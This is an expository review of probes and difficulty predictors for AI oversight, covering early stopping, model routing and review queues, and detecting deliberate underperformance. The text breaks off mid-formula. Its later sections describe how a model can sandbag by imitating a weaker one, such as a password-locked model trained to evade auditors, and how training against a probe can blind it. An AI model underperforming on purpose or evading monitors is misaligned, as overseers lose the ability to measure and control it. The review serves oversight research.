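Probes may be more accurate when there is an answer to evaluate. Reasoning models often propose an answer, write a word like "wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six models at such words and labelled each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They then trained small probes, many of them linear, on the activations at the end of each part. AUROC was generally above 0.7. It exceeded 0.9 in one test, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

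They also used the probe to end the reasoning early. When an 8-billion-parameter model stopped at the first answer with a probe score above 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens on MATH and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell to 88.2%. When the model instead stopped after the same number of answers on every problem, its accuracy was up to five percentage points lower than with the probe for similar token savings.

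These results are useful whatever the probe detects, but they don't establish that it can tell right answers from wrong ones on the same problem. A probe that only recognised easy problems would also score well, because it would stop the model early on those and let it continue on hard ones. A fixed stopping point is a weak comparison because it can't adjust to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem, and Bulut predicts that the probe's advantage would be much smaller in such a test. Zhang and colleagues' data could settle the question, since one piece of reasoning can contain both right and wrong answers.

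Later studies that made the comparison found that some signal remains. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe that reads activations between the reasoning and the answer had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Both values are clearly above chance, but 0.07 to 0.24 below the probe's pooled AUROC. The probe also did no better than counting how often the model gave each answer across several attempts.

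*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a higher within-question result of 74%, but text classifiers matched it. The same test on GSM8K had too little data to show whether there was any effect.

Kirin's earlier tests also show how a probe can appear to predict an answer that is already in the text of the attempt. The tests cut off each attempt at the line for the final answer, but 56% of the attempts that gave a usable answer had stated the correct conclusion by then.

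Even a probe that detects wrong answers may miss the failures an overseer most wants to catch. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions by two Qwen3 models and restarted them from many points. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. In other attempts, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, it could have succeeded until one step, after which it almost never recovered.

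Subhnil and colleagues' probe, applied to complete solutions, had a pooled AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and to 47% of those the model could still have rescued. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. No single probe they tested located the ruinous step better than a rule based only on the length of the solution.

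### When stopping an attempt pays

Ending an attempt because it has probably found the answer is fairly safe, since the overseer keeps the answer. Abandoning one because it will probably fail is riskier, since the overseer might discard an attempt that would have succeeded and can save only the tokens it had yet to use.

Suppose 80 of 100 attempts would succeed, and a monitor flags half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 allows. Stopping every flagged attempt would end 10 failures early but also lose 8 successes.

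Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying Laguna's recorded attempts at 250 tasks with a fixed budget of tokens. Their best policies chose the tasks with the highest estimated chance of success relative to the tokens they would use. Adding a monitor that could stop attempts after five turns led to 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks solved on average, which is consistent with no effect. Using the monitor alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks did, and was no better than trying every task in turn.

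They then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping attempts began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder attempts, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget, and come from replayed attempts rather than live ones, but the real monitors fall too far below them for small improvements to be enough.

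Waiting longer should help because the signal grows over time. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system by Wang and colleagues, raises no alarms during the first 20 steps and was trained partly on pairs of attempts at the same task. It cut token use by 15% to 20% while stopping 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. But according to Shi and Assunção, restarting from scratch after the system's alarms raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

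Repairing a failing attempt is no easier than replacing it. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a probe estimated midway through a solution how likely it was to end in a correct answer. When the estimate was low, the model asked a question about its work, another copy of the model usually answered, and the first copy rewrote the step. The probe's estimates were reasonably accurate, but these interventions spoiled correct attempts as often as they fixed wrong ones.

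The 0.84 threshold doesn't apply to inspection, because an overseer who inspects an attempt that is going well and lets it continue loses only time. But early monitors perform so close to chance that an overseer choosing which of several attempts at one task to inspect would do almost as well by picking at random.

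## Sending hard cases to stronger oversight

A predictor that only separates hard tasks from easy ones can help an overseer decide who should handle each task, even though early warnings are too weak to identify which attempts to stop. The best evidence comes from routing tasks between models to save money. Sending tasks to a human reviewer is more complicated because the reviewer may not notice the error.

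### Routing between models

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chooses among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a DeepSeek-trained Qwen model of the same size, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For a problem x, it picks the option i with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) − λcᵢ.

Here pᵢ(x) is a probe's estimate of the chance that option i will solve the problem, and cᵢ is that option's average cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. λ sets how much predicted success the router will give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the router picks the expensive model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, so it picks the cheap one.

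The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems. An option counts as solving a problem if the most common of its five answers is right. The costs are based on a commercial provider's prices.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B only | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B only, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B only, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B only, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
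| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router based on item response theory | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Router based on agreement between answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Cheapest option that succeeds (perfect knowledge) | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The IRT router saved little because it sent 94% of the problems to the high setting. The agreement router uses a lot of compute because every option has to answer every problem before the router can choose one.

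With λ = 0.10, the probe router matched the accuracy of the high setting for about 70% less money. But using the medium setting for every problem cost 71% less than using the high one and was only 0.6 points less accurate. Compared with the medium setting, the router solved about 35 more problems for 7% more money. The result for λ = 0, where the router ignored cost, is better evidence that the probes are useful. The router was more accurate than any single option, so it must have found some problems that a usually weaker option was more likely to solve.

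On AIME 2025, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matched the high setting's accuracy of 93.3% at 37% lower cost, although their itemised figures of $1.13 and $1.74 give 35%. But this is the 30-problem test on which the probe for the high setting did worse than chance. The router sent 16 problems to the high setting and 14 to cheaper options, nearly all to the medium one. The medium setting solved three fewer problems than the high one, so the router mainly had to keep those three out of the 14. Choosing 14 problems at random would do this about one time in seven, and trying several values of λ raises that chance. On GSM8K, the router was no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached the same 94.5% at slightly lower cost.

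A simpler version with two models is closer to how an overseer might work. The cheaper model handles each problem unless its probe predicts a low chance of success, in which case the problem goes to the stronger model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, this matched the stronger model's performance on MATH at 17% lower cost.

The method needs a separate probe for each option, trained on that option's own results. For MATH, this takes about 37,500 attempts per option, five at each of 7,500 problems. Every candidate model also has to read each new question, though this takes little compute compared with answering it. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the extra reading, since simple classifiers on the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were competitive with more complex routers. Those classifiers still need training on each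 candidate's results.

### More attempts at harder problems

A difficulty score can also determine how many times one model tries a problem. Majority voting often uses 40 solutions for every problem. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell the easiest MATH problems from the hardest, using only activations that differed on average between difficulty levels. If the probe rates a new problem as easy, the model answers it once. Otherwise, the model starts with five solutions and adds more until over half agree.

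On MATH500, three small models used 76% to 87% fewer samples than the fixed 40. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +2.9 percentage points. On AIME problems, they used 25% to 55% fewer samples, and accuracy stayed the same or changed by one problem in thirty.

The stopping rule probably explains most of the saving. Gemma 3 4B used an average of 5.2 samples on MATH500. If the probe rated half of the problems as easy, the other half needed about 9.3 samples each. Without the probe, the easy problems would have needed at least five samples each, which would raise the average to a little over seven. By this estimate, the stopping rule reduced the average from 40 to about seven, and the probe reduced it from seven to five. Yoon and colleagues compare their method with three others that also stop early. Those methods need 11 to 14 samples here, but they require much stronger agreement before stopping.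 Applying the same stopping rule to every problem, without the probe, would show how much the probe adds.

### What makes a review worthwhile

When a router sends a problem to a stronger model, that model solves the problem afresh. A human reviewer usually checks an existing answer, and the value of doing so is roughly

P(wrong) × harm if wrong × P(reviewer notices the error) − cost of the review.

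Model difficulty relates to the first term and human difficulty to the third. Suppose one output has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would notice 20% of such errors. A second output has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would notice 80% of such errors. If an error does equal harm in both, reviewing the second output is worth twice as much (0.16 against 0.08), yet ranking by model difficulty would put the first output ahead.

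Ranking by human difficulty could be even worse. It would give reviewers the work they are least able to judge, and models get much of that work right, as with the medical exam questions. But a problem that is hard to solve isn't always hard to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take years, but checking them only takes a quick multiplication. None of the probes described so far predicts how often reviewers notice errors, which we would need to know for the third term.

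In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing answers for review, one ranking them by risk alone and the other by the product of risk, correctability and impact. They used 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, of which 360 were wrong, and each method could select only 144 for review. Nearly all the answers that either method selected were wrong. But a reviewer could use the available evidence to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the product.

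The experiment had no human reviewers. The researchers created the errors and set rules for which types were correctable, so the size of the gain depends on those rules. The value ranking never selected claims that overstated a finding's scope, because it scored them as nearly impossible to correct. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, the value ranking left more harm than the risk ranking. An overseer using the value ranking would need another check for serious errors that are hard to correct.

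### Learning when to defer

Machine learning has two established ways to decide when a model should not answer a case itself. In selective prediction, a classifier withholds its answer when its confidence is below a threshold. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel studied in 2018, the decision depends on the expert's abilities as well as the model's. If all errors are equally bad, the model should hand over a case when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for asking.

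Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that even a well-informed second opinion has no value if it can't change the decision. If a doctor will treat a patient unless disease is very unlikely, raising the estimated probability of disease from 60% to 80% doesn't change the treatment. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a classifier and five radiologists who each assessed five conditions. Under each policy, a radiologist reviewed 20% of the cases. The table shows the average gain per case over no review. A correct decision earns 1 point, except where the heading gives it 5.

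| Policy for choosing cases | All correct decisions earn 1 | Detecting disease earns 5 | Correctly ruling it out earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Learned deferral | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
| Expected value of the radiologist's opinion | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |

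When all correct decisions counted equally, ranking by uncertainty gained nearly twice as much as random review. When detecting disease counted for more, ranking by uncertainty did worse than policies that accounted for the difference. In the last column, review hardly helped however the researchers chose the cases, because the classifier was rarely close to the point where the decision would change. Learned deferral did slightly worse than random choice in the first column, so using more information about the expert doesn't guarantee a better review queue.

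An overseer often has to decide whether to accept an output or block it. If the overseer would block any command with at least a 1% chance of harm, the command most worth reviewing may be one with a predicted risk near 1%, rather than the one with the highest predicted risk.

### Experiments with reviewers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested routing cases to people. An AI system and paid online participants separately judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed.

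The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the participants' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the participants 71.3%. Using the participants' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly high, but using the participants' verdicts below the threshold improved on the system alone for a range of thresholds.

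Showing reviewers the web evidence the system had found raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. When they also saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they did worse on sentences the system had misjudged, because they followed the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns of the same risk from persuasive explanations. With more practice, reviewers no longer benefited from the evidence, and seeing the full output with the verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. An overseer who sends hard cases to people should therefore be careful about telling them what the model concluded.

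In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's errors in content moderation from its answer probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called a case inconclusive. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a missed error, so even with a perfect reviewer, a review lowers the expected cost only if the chance of an error is above 64%.

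For GPT-4o-mini, they report a total cost of $38 with the classifier and $132 with the best simple uncertainty measure. But their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then also subtracts it. A perfect classifier would therefore have a negative cost. Counting the benefit once gives about $123 with the classifier, about $219 with the simple measure, and $127 for accepting every decision. The saving in reviewers' time is more impressive. The figures imply that the classifier caught about 100 of the 150 errors with 148 reviews, while the simple measure needed 331 reviews to catch about 103. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the classifier ranked errors better than simple measures for some models and worse for others.

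### A budget of 200 reviews

Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks and fails 100, and an overseer can review 200. Random review would find 20 failures on average. To estimate how many a difficulty score would find, assume that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both successes and failures, and that the average for failures is higher by d. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

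AUROC = Φ(d/√2), so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

An AUROC of 0.64 gives d = 0.51, and 0.78 gives d = 1.09. These are the average scores that Lugoloobi and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-20B at high and low effort, although the lower one depends heavily on two AIME failures. The overseer reviews every task whose score is above a threshold t, measured from the average score for successes. The threshold has to satisfy

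900 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 100 × (1 − Φ(t − d)) = 200.

The first term is the number of successes in the queue, and the second is the number of failures.

| Method | Threshold | Successes reviewed | Failures reviewed | Failures not reviewed | Failure rate in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 180 | 20 | 80 | 10.0% |
| AUROC 0.64 | 0.90 | 165 | 35 | 65 | 8.1% |
| AUROC 0.78 | 0.99 | 146 | 54 | 46 | 5.8% |

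Selecting cases with the better score sends reviewers nearly three times as many failures as random selection, but 46 failures still go unreviewed. If reviewers notice 70% of the failures they see, they correct only 38, and 62 remain. Adding reviewers would help only gradually. Covering 90 of the 100 failures would take about 610 reviews with an AUROC of 0.78 and about 790 with an AUROC of 0.64.

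A less accurate probe can still leave fewer errors after review if the model has improved. Out of 1,000 MATH problems, GPT-OSS-20B would fail about 134 at low effort and 80 at high effort. Suppose the probe AUROCs of 0.78 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort applied to these problems, and reviewers corrected every failure they saw. Reviewing 200 problems chosen by the probe would then leave about 64 failures at low effort and 52 at high effort.

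### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Critics often object that this kind of review misses confident errors, which may be the most dangerous because nothing else draws attention to them. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI system made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no reviewer's verdict could correct them. A model that deliberately failed tasks that looked easy could escape review in the same way.

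The best reply is to review a random sample of the low-scoring tasks as well. In the example with an AUROC of 0.78, suppose the overseer reviews the 160 highest-scoring tasks and 40 chosen at random from the rest. The overseer then finds about 50 failures instead of 54, but learns how often the lower-scoring tasks fail. One batch gives only a rough estimate, but if the true failure rate is about 6%, the standard error after ten batches would be about 1.2 percentage points.

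For classifiers of network data, *PairAudit* (2026) keeps the number of reviews fixed but changes which cases are reviewed, to find errors that ranking by uncertainty alone would leave unreviewed. Random checks are still necessary to measure what any such ranking misses.

### Changing tasks and settings

A threshold may stop working when the tasks change or the model reasons for longer. Suppose the overseer in the example always reviews tasks that score above 0.99. If the failure rate doubles to 20% but the score distributions for successes and failures stay the same, the queue grows only from 200 to 238 tasks, while failures below the threshold double from 46 to 92. An overseer who watches only the length of the queue could easily miss this increase.

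Reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring tasks keeps the workload steady but hides the change completely. Yoon and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it sets the threshold at each dataset's average predicted difficulty. The probe therefore probably rated about half of the AIME problems as easy, although the models solved at most a sixth of them.

A probe can also rank failures less accurately on a dataset it wasn't trained on. For GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on MATH ranked GSM8K failures about as well as probes trained on GSM8K. But for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, the MATH probe's AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.52, compared with 0.64 for the probe trained on GSM8K.

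Reviewers' findings provide new labels for retraining the probe, but mostly for tasks that already had high scores. Random checks supply labels for the rest. Training on a wider range of conditions from the start also helps. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) compares probes trained in one language with probes trained on the same total number of examples spread across ten languages. It chooses layers by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This score can reveal a shift in the probabilities that AUROC would miss.

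### Overseers without access to activations

Regulators, customers and outside auditors usually can't read the activations of a commercial model. The developer could run the probe and share its scores, but the overseer would then have to trust the developer.

An outside overseer could instead use the classifier by Bachar and colleagues, which needs only outputs and their probabilities, or the method by Mozafari and colleagues, which needs only a separate model to write candidate answers. Mozafari and colleagues suggest using their method to send hard questions to a person, but they haven't tested this. The overseer could also run the questions through a model with public weights and train a probe on its activations to predict when the commercial model will fail. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's on full test sets, so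 the loss might be small. The overseer would still need enough graded answers from the commercial model to train the probe.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, and models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable, which makes other signals more valuable.

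### Training against the probe

If developers reward a model for low predicted difficulty, they may ruin the probe. Training could shift the activations along the direction the probe reads, which would lower the difficulty scores without making the model more likely to succeed.

Developers could weaken the probe even if they never reward low scores directly. If they penalise the errors that reviewers find and treat everything else as correct, the model learns to avoid errors that get high scores but is still rewarded for those that get low scores. After enough training, most of the remaining failures could be ones the probe doesn't detect, even if it still works on the old tasks.

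Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe's scores out of the reward and having reviewers also grade randomly chosen outputs for training. They can also keep a second probe, trained on different problems, that isn't used to choose outputs for review. Growing disagreement between the two probes would be a warning, though both could fail together if they rely on similar directions. None of these studies trained a model against a difficulty probe, so it is unclear how quickly the probe would fail or how well these precautions would work.

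## Detecting deliberate underperformance from the pattern of answers

So far, a failed task has meant one that the model tried and couldn't do. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The term's current use for AI comes from *AI Sandbagging* (2024), where van der Weij and colleagues define it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, and that either a model or the people running it could shape the scores.

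Developers use tests for dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model hiding such an ability could be deployed with too few safeguards. A model can hide an ability without planning to. For example, if developers train it not to refuse questions openly, it may learn to give poor answers instead.

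### Failures in the wrong order

An honest test-taker with low ability fails mostly hard questions. Someone who fails on purpose has to choose which questions to get wrong, and may not reproduce that pattern. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Frederick and Foster with 100 two-choice puzzles of varying difficulty. Honest people's performance fell gradually as the puzzles got harder. People faking an impairment did worse than chance on the easy puzzles and moved towards chance on the harder ones.

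Van der Weij and colleagues proposed a similar check for AI that compares a model's accuracy at different levels of difficulty. It requires difficulty estimates and the model's answers, but no access to activations.

Person-fit statistics reduce this comparison to one number. The version called l_z starts from the IRT probability Pᵢ that a test-taker of a given ability answers question i correctly. The log-likelihood l of a set of answers is the sum of ln Pᵢ for each right answer and ln(1 − Pᵢ) for each wrong one. Then

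l_z = (l − E) / √V,

where E is the expected value of l and V is its variance:

E = Σ [Pᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

V = Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)[ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))]².

A strongly negative l_z means the answers are much less plausible than usual for someone of that ability. Suppose a test has five questions, all with a discrimination of 1, and the test-taker's ability is fixed at 0.

| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Added to l if right | Added to l if wrong |
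|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| −1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | −0.13 |

For these questions, E is −2.59 and √V is 1.11. A test-taker who passes only the three easiest has l = −1.57, so l_z is about +0.9. One who passes only the three hardest has l = −7.57, so l_z is about −4.5. Both score three out of five, but an honest test-taker with this ability would produce the first pattern about one time in five and the second about one time in 2,000.

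In practice, the examiner has to estimate ability from the same answers, which makes the answers look more plausible than they should. Snijders developed a correction for this, which *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) re-examines. The examiner can also ignore the theoretical distribution and set the threshold using the scores of real test-takers.

### A test on refusals

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the second approach. They fitted IRT to the responses of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, then tested person-fit on part of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A refusal counts as a right answer here, so "ability" is a model's tendency to refuse, and a "difficult" item is a request that most models comply with.

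The sandbagging also differed from failing on purpose because it made the models score higher than they normally would and look safer than they were. The researchers used system prompts to tell the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The prompts applied either to every request (uniform sandbagging), only to the type of harm the model was worst at refusing (targeted), or only to requests containing a trigger phrase (triggered).

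At a threshold of −0.87, person-fit flagged 10% of 171 models behaving normally. It flagged 90% of the targeted runs and 97% of the triggered ones, but only 35% of the uniform ones. A model produces an implausible pattern if it suddenly refuses difficult requests of one type while still complying with easier ones of another, but usually not if it becomes more cautious about everything.

A second check estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 points on the IRT scale, while the other two kinds raised it by about 0.3. The second check caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs, depending on the kind of sandbagging.

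These rates are rough, because each combination of prompt wording and type of sandbagging had only 10 or 11 runs. For uniform sandbagging, person-fit caught 7 of 10 runs when the prompt offered the model an incentive, but only 4 of 21 with the other two wordings. The 10% false-positive rate is for person-fit alone, and adding the second check can raise it but not lower it. The second check also needs an earlier estimate from when the model answered honestly, which an overseer won't have for a new model or one that has always sandbagged.

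The models were following a prompt and had no training in sandbagging or avoiding detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be harder to catch if it adapts its answers to each test. Their results also don't show how well person-fit would detect a model that hides its ability to solve problems.

### Why a good imitation passes

Person-fit statistics have trouble detecting uniform sandbagging because the IRT formula uses only the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. If a model with an ability of 2 answers as if its ability were 0, it has the same chance of success on every question as an honest model with an ability of 0. No statistic based only on right and wrong answers can then distinguish the two.

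Spoiling answers at random is a cruder method, and it leaves evidence. The last column of this table shows a model with an ability of 2 that spoils 38% of its answers this way.

| Difficulty | Honest, ability 0 | Ability 2, imitating ability 0 | Ability 2, spoiling 38% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 88% | 61% |
| −1 | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 31% |

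All three models get half of the questions right on average. On a long enough test, the third would stand out by failing too many easy questions and passing too many hard ones.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, showed that a model can learn the better method. One team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they called Cedar, to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless its input contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among five models, and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It put the chance of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar and at over 90% for each of the three honest models.

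Cedar's mistakes looked natural. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but 8 without it. The small model answered 6. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbaggers were harder to detect when they had learned from the outputs of a genuinely weaker model than from a model instructed to underperform.

Without such training, a model would have to work out which questions a weaker model would fail. Models rate difficulty poorly when asked, but probes find information about difficulty in models' activations. That information might help a model identify those questions, if the model can use it.

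### Scoring below chance

Neuropsychologists use symptom validity testing to detect people who fake memory loss or other impairments. The examiner asks questions with two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half implies that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 such questions, a guesser would score 41 or lower less than 5% of the time.

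*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing at random would get ten in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time.

In laboratory studies, tests for deliberate underperformance catch 40% to 60% of people who are faking and correctly clear about 95% of people who aren't, according to Orthey and colleagues. Around 40% of fakers avoid the right answers, but 45% to 50% deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

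Orthey and colleagues tried to catch this second group by varying how difficult the questions looked. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness, then showed them a red square and a green square and asked them to pick the green one. For 36 students, the colours were faint in some trials and strong in others. This wouldn't matter to someone who couldn't tell the colours apart, but for 28% of the fakers, whether they answered correctly varied with the strength of the colours. The same test wrongly flagged 5% of simulated honest test-takers.

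Below-chance scores are harder to detect when questions have more options. With ten options, a guesser gets ten questions in a row wrong 35% of the time. Getting 66 in a row wrong with ten options is about as unlikely as getting ten in a row wrong with two.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the method on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics after being prompted to underperform deliberately. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

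Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They could avoid right answers, though, since their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when the prompt told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. Llama-3-8B did follow the instruction to underperform, but mainly by favouring certain positions, choosing option E or F 58% of the time regardless of where the right answer was.

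Tempting wrong answers might have happened to fall in those positions, so Cacioli rotated the options in the option-order study. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. Without the instruction, it answered 38% correctly overall.

Llama's answers still depended partly on content. It chose E about half the time, so if it had ignored content, it would have been right about half the time when the answer was at E, but it was right more often than that. After the rotation, it kept the same letter on 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation that it was following position.

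A model's preference for one answer position is easy to detect, but whether the preference appears depends on the exact instruction. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two 8-billion-parameter Llama models six instructions to do badly. When told to identify the right answer and then choose another, one model chose option I 99.9% of the time and the other 87%. They also chose I when the prompt contained no question. A vague instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points but hardly changed how often the models chose each position, so a check on positions would have missed the underperformance.

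The models still did worse on harder questions when given the vague instruction or the standard sandbagging one. The correlation between difficulty and correctness was about −0.57 with the vague instruction and −0.37 with the standard one. A question counted as difficult only if the same model had got it wrong when answering honestly. If sandbagging models still tend to fail the questions they would fail honestly, they will be harder to detect with person-fit statistics.

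Larger models might be better at avoiding right answers, which could make below-chance scores a useful sign of deliberate underperformance. But a model that understood the test could also aim for a plausible score, as many people do.

### Honest failures on easy questions

All of this assumes that honest models rarely fail easy questions, and whether that is true depends on what "easy" means. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that are easy for people are mostly easy for models too, but that models made errors at every level of difficulty.

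Newer models still make such errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 93.4%. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had more trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. An overseer who used human difficulty to look for sandbagging on this test would therefore suspect many honest models.

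However, Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the results don't show how common such failures are on ordinary tests. On the exams Li and colleagues studied, models rarely struggled with questions that people found easy.

A model can unintentionally get a question wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer it, so finding that knowledge is not enough to prove sandbagging. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The best of 12 models avoided only 55% of 1,145 traps of this kind, which the researchers had selected because they caused failures. When the researchers removed the misleading framing, the models often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

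Errors in the answer key can also make a model look as if it is underperforming deliberately. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that most apparent errors on many simple benchmarks came from wrong labels or badly written questions. Almost every model still made some mistakes on the corrected benchmarks.

Estimating difficulty from models' results, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem. For example, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same version of a spatial puzzle. IRT fitted to those models would rate it as hard, so another model's failure on it would not suggest deliberate underperformance.

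But the reference models must be honest. If most of them sandbag on questions about a dangerous ability, those questions will get high difficulty estimates under IRT, and deliberate failures on them will look normal. An honest model with an unusual mix of strengths could also trigger a false alarm.

False alarms matter most when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag selectively, and person-fit flags 90% of them and 10% of the others. It would flag about 14 models, of which 9 or 10 would be honest.

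## Detecting deliberate underperformance from internal signals

A model that imitates a weaker one well can pass person-fit tests and every other check on its pattern of answers, but its activations may still reflect the ability it is hiding. Suppose a probe trained on honest attempts estimates that a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem, and the model fails. An overseer could flag that failure for investigation, because the model seems to have done worse than it could.

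A single failure of this kind means little, since an honest model would fail one such problem in twenty. The evidence builds up over a whole test. If pᵢ is the predicted chance of success on question i, and F is the number of failures, the overseer can compute

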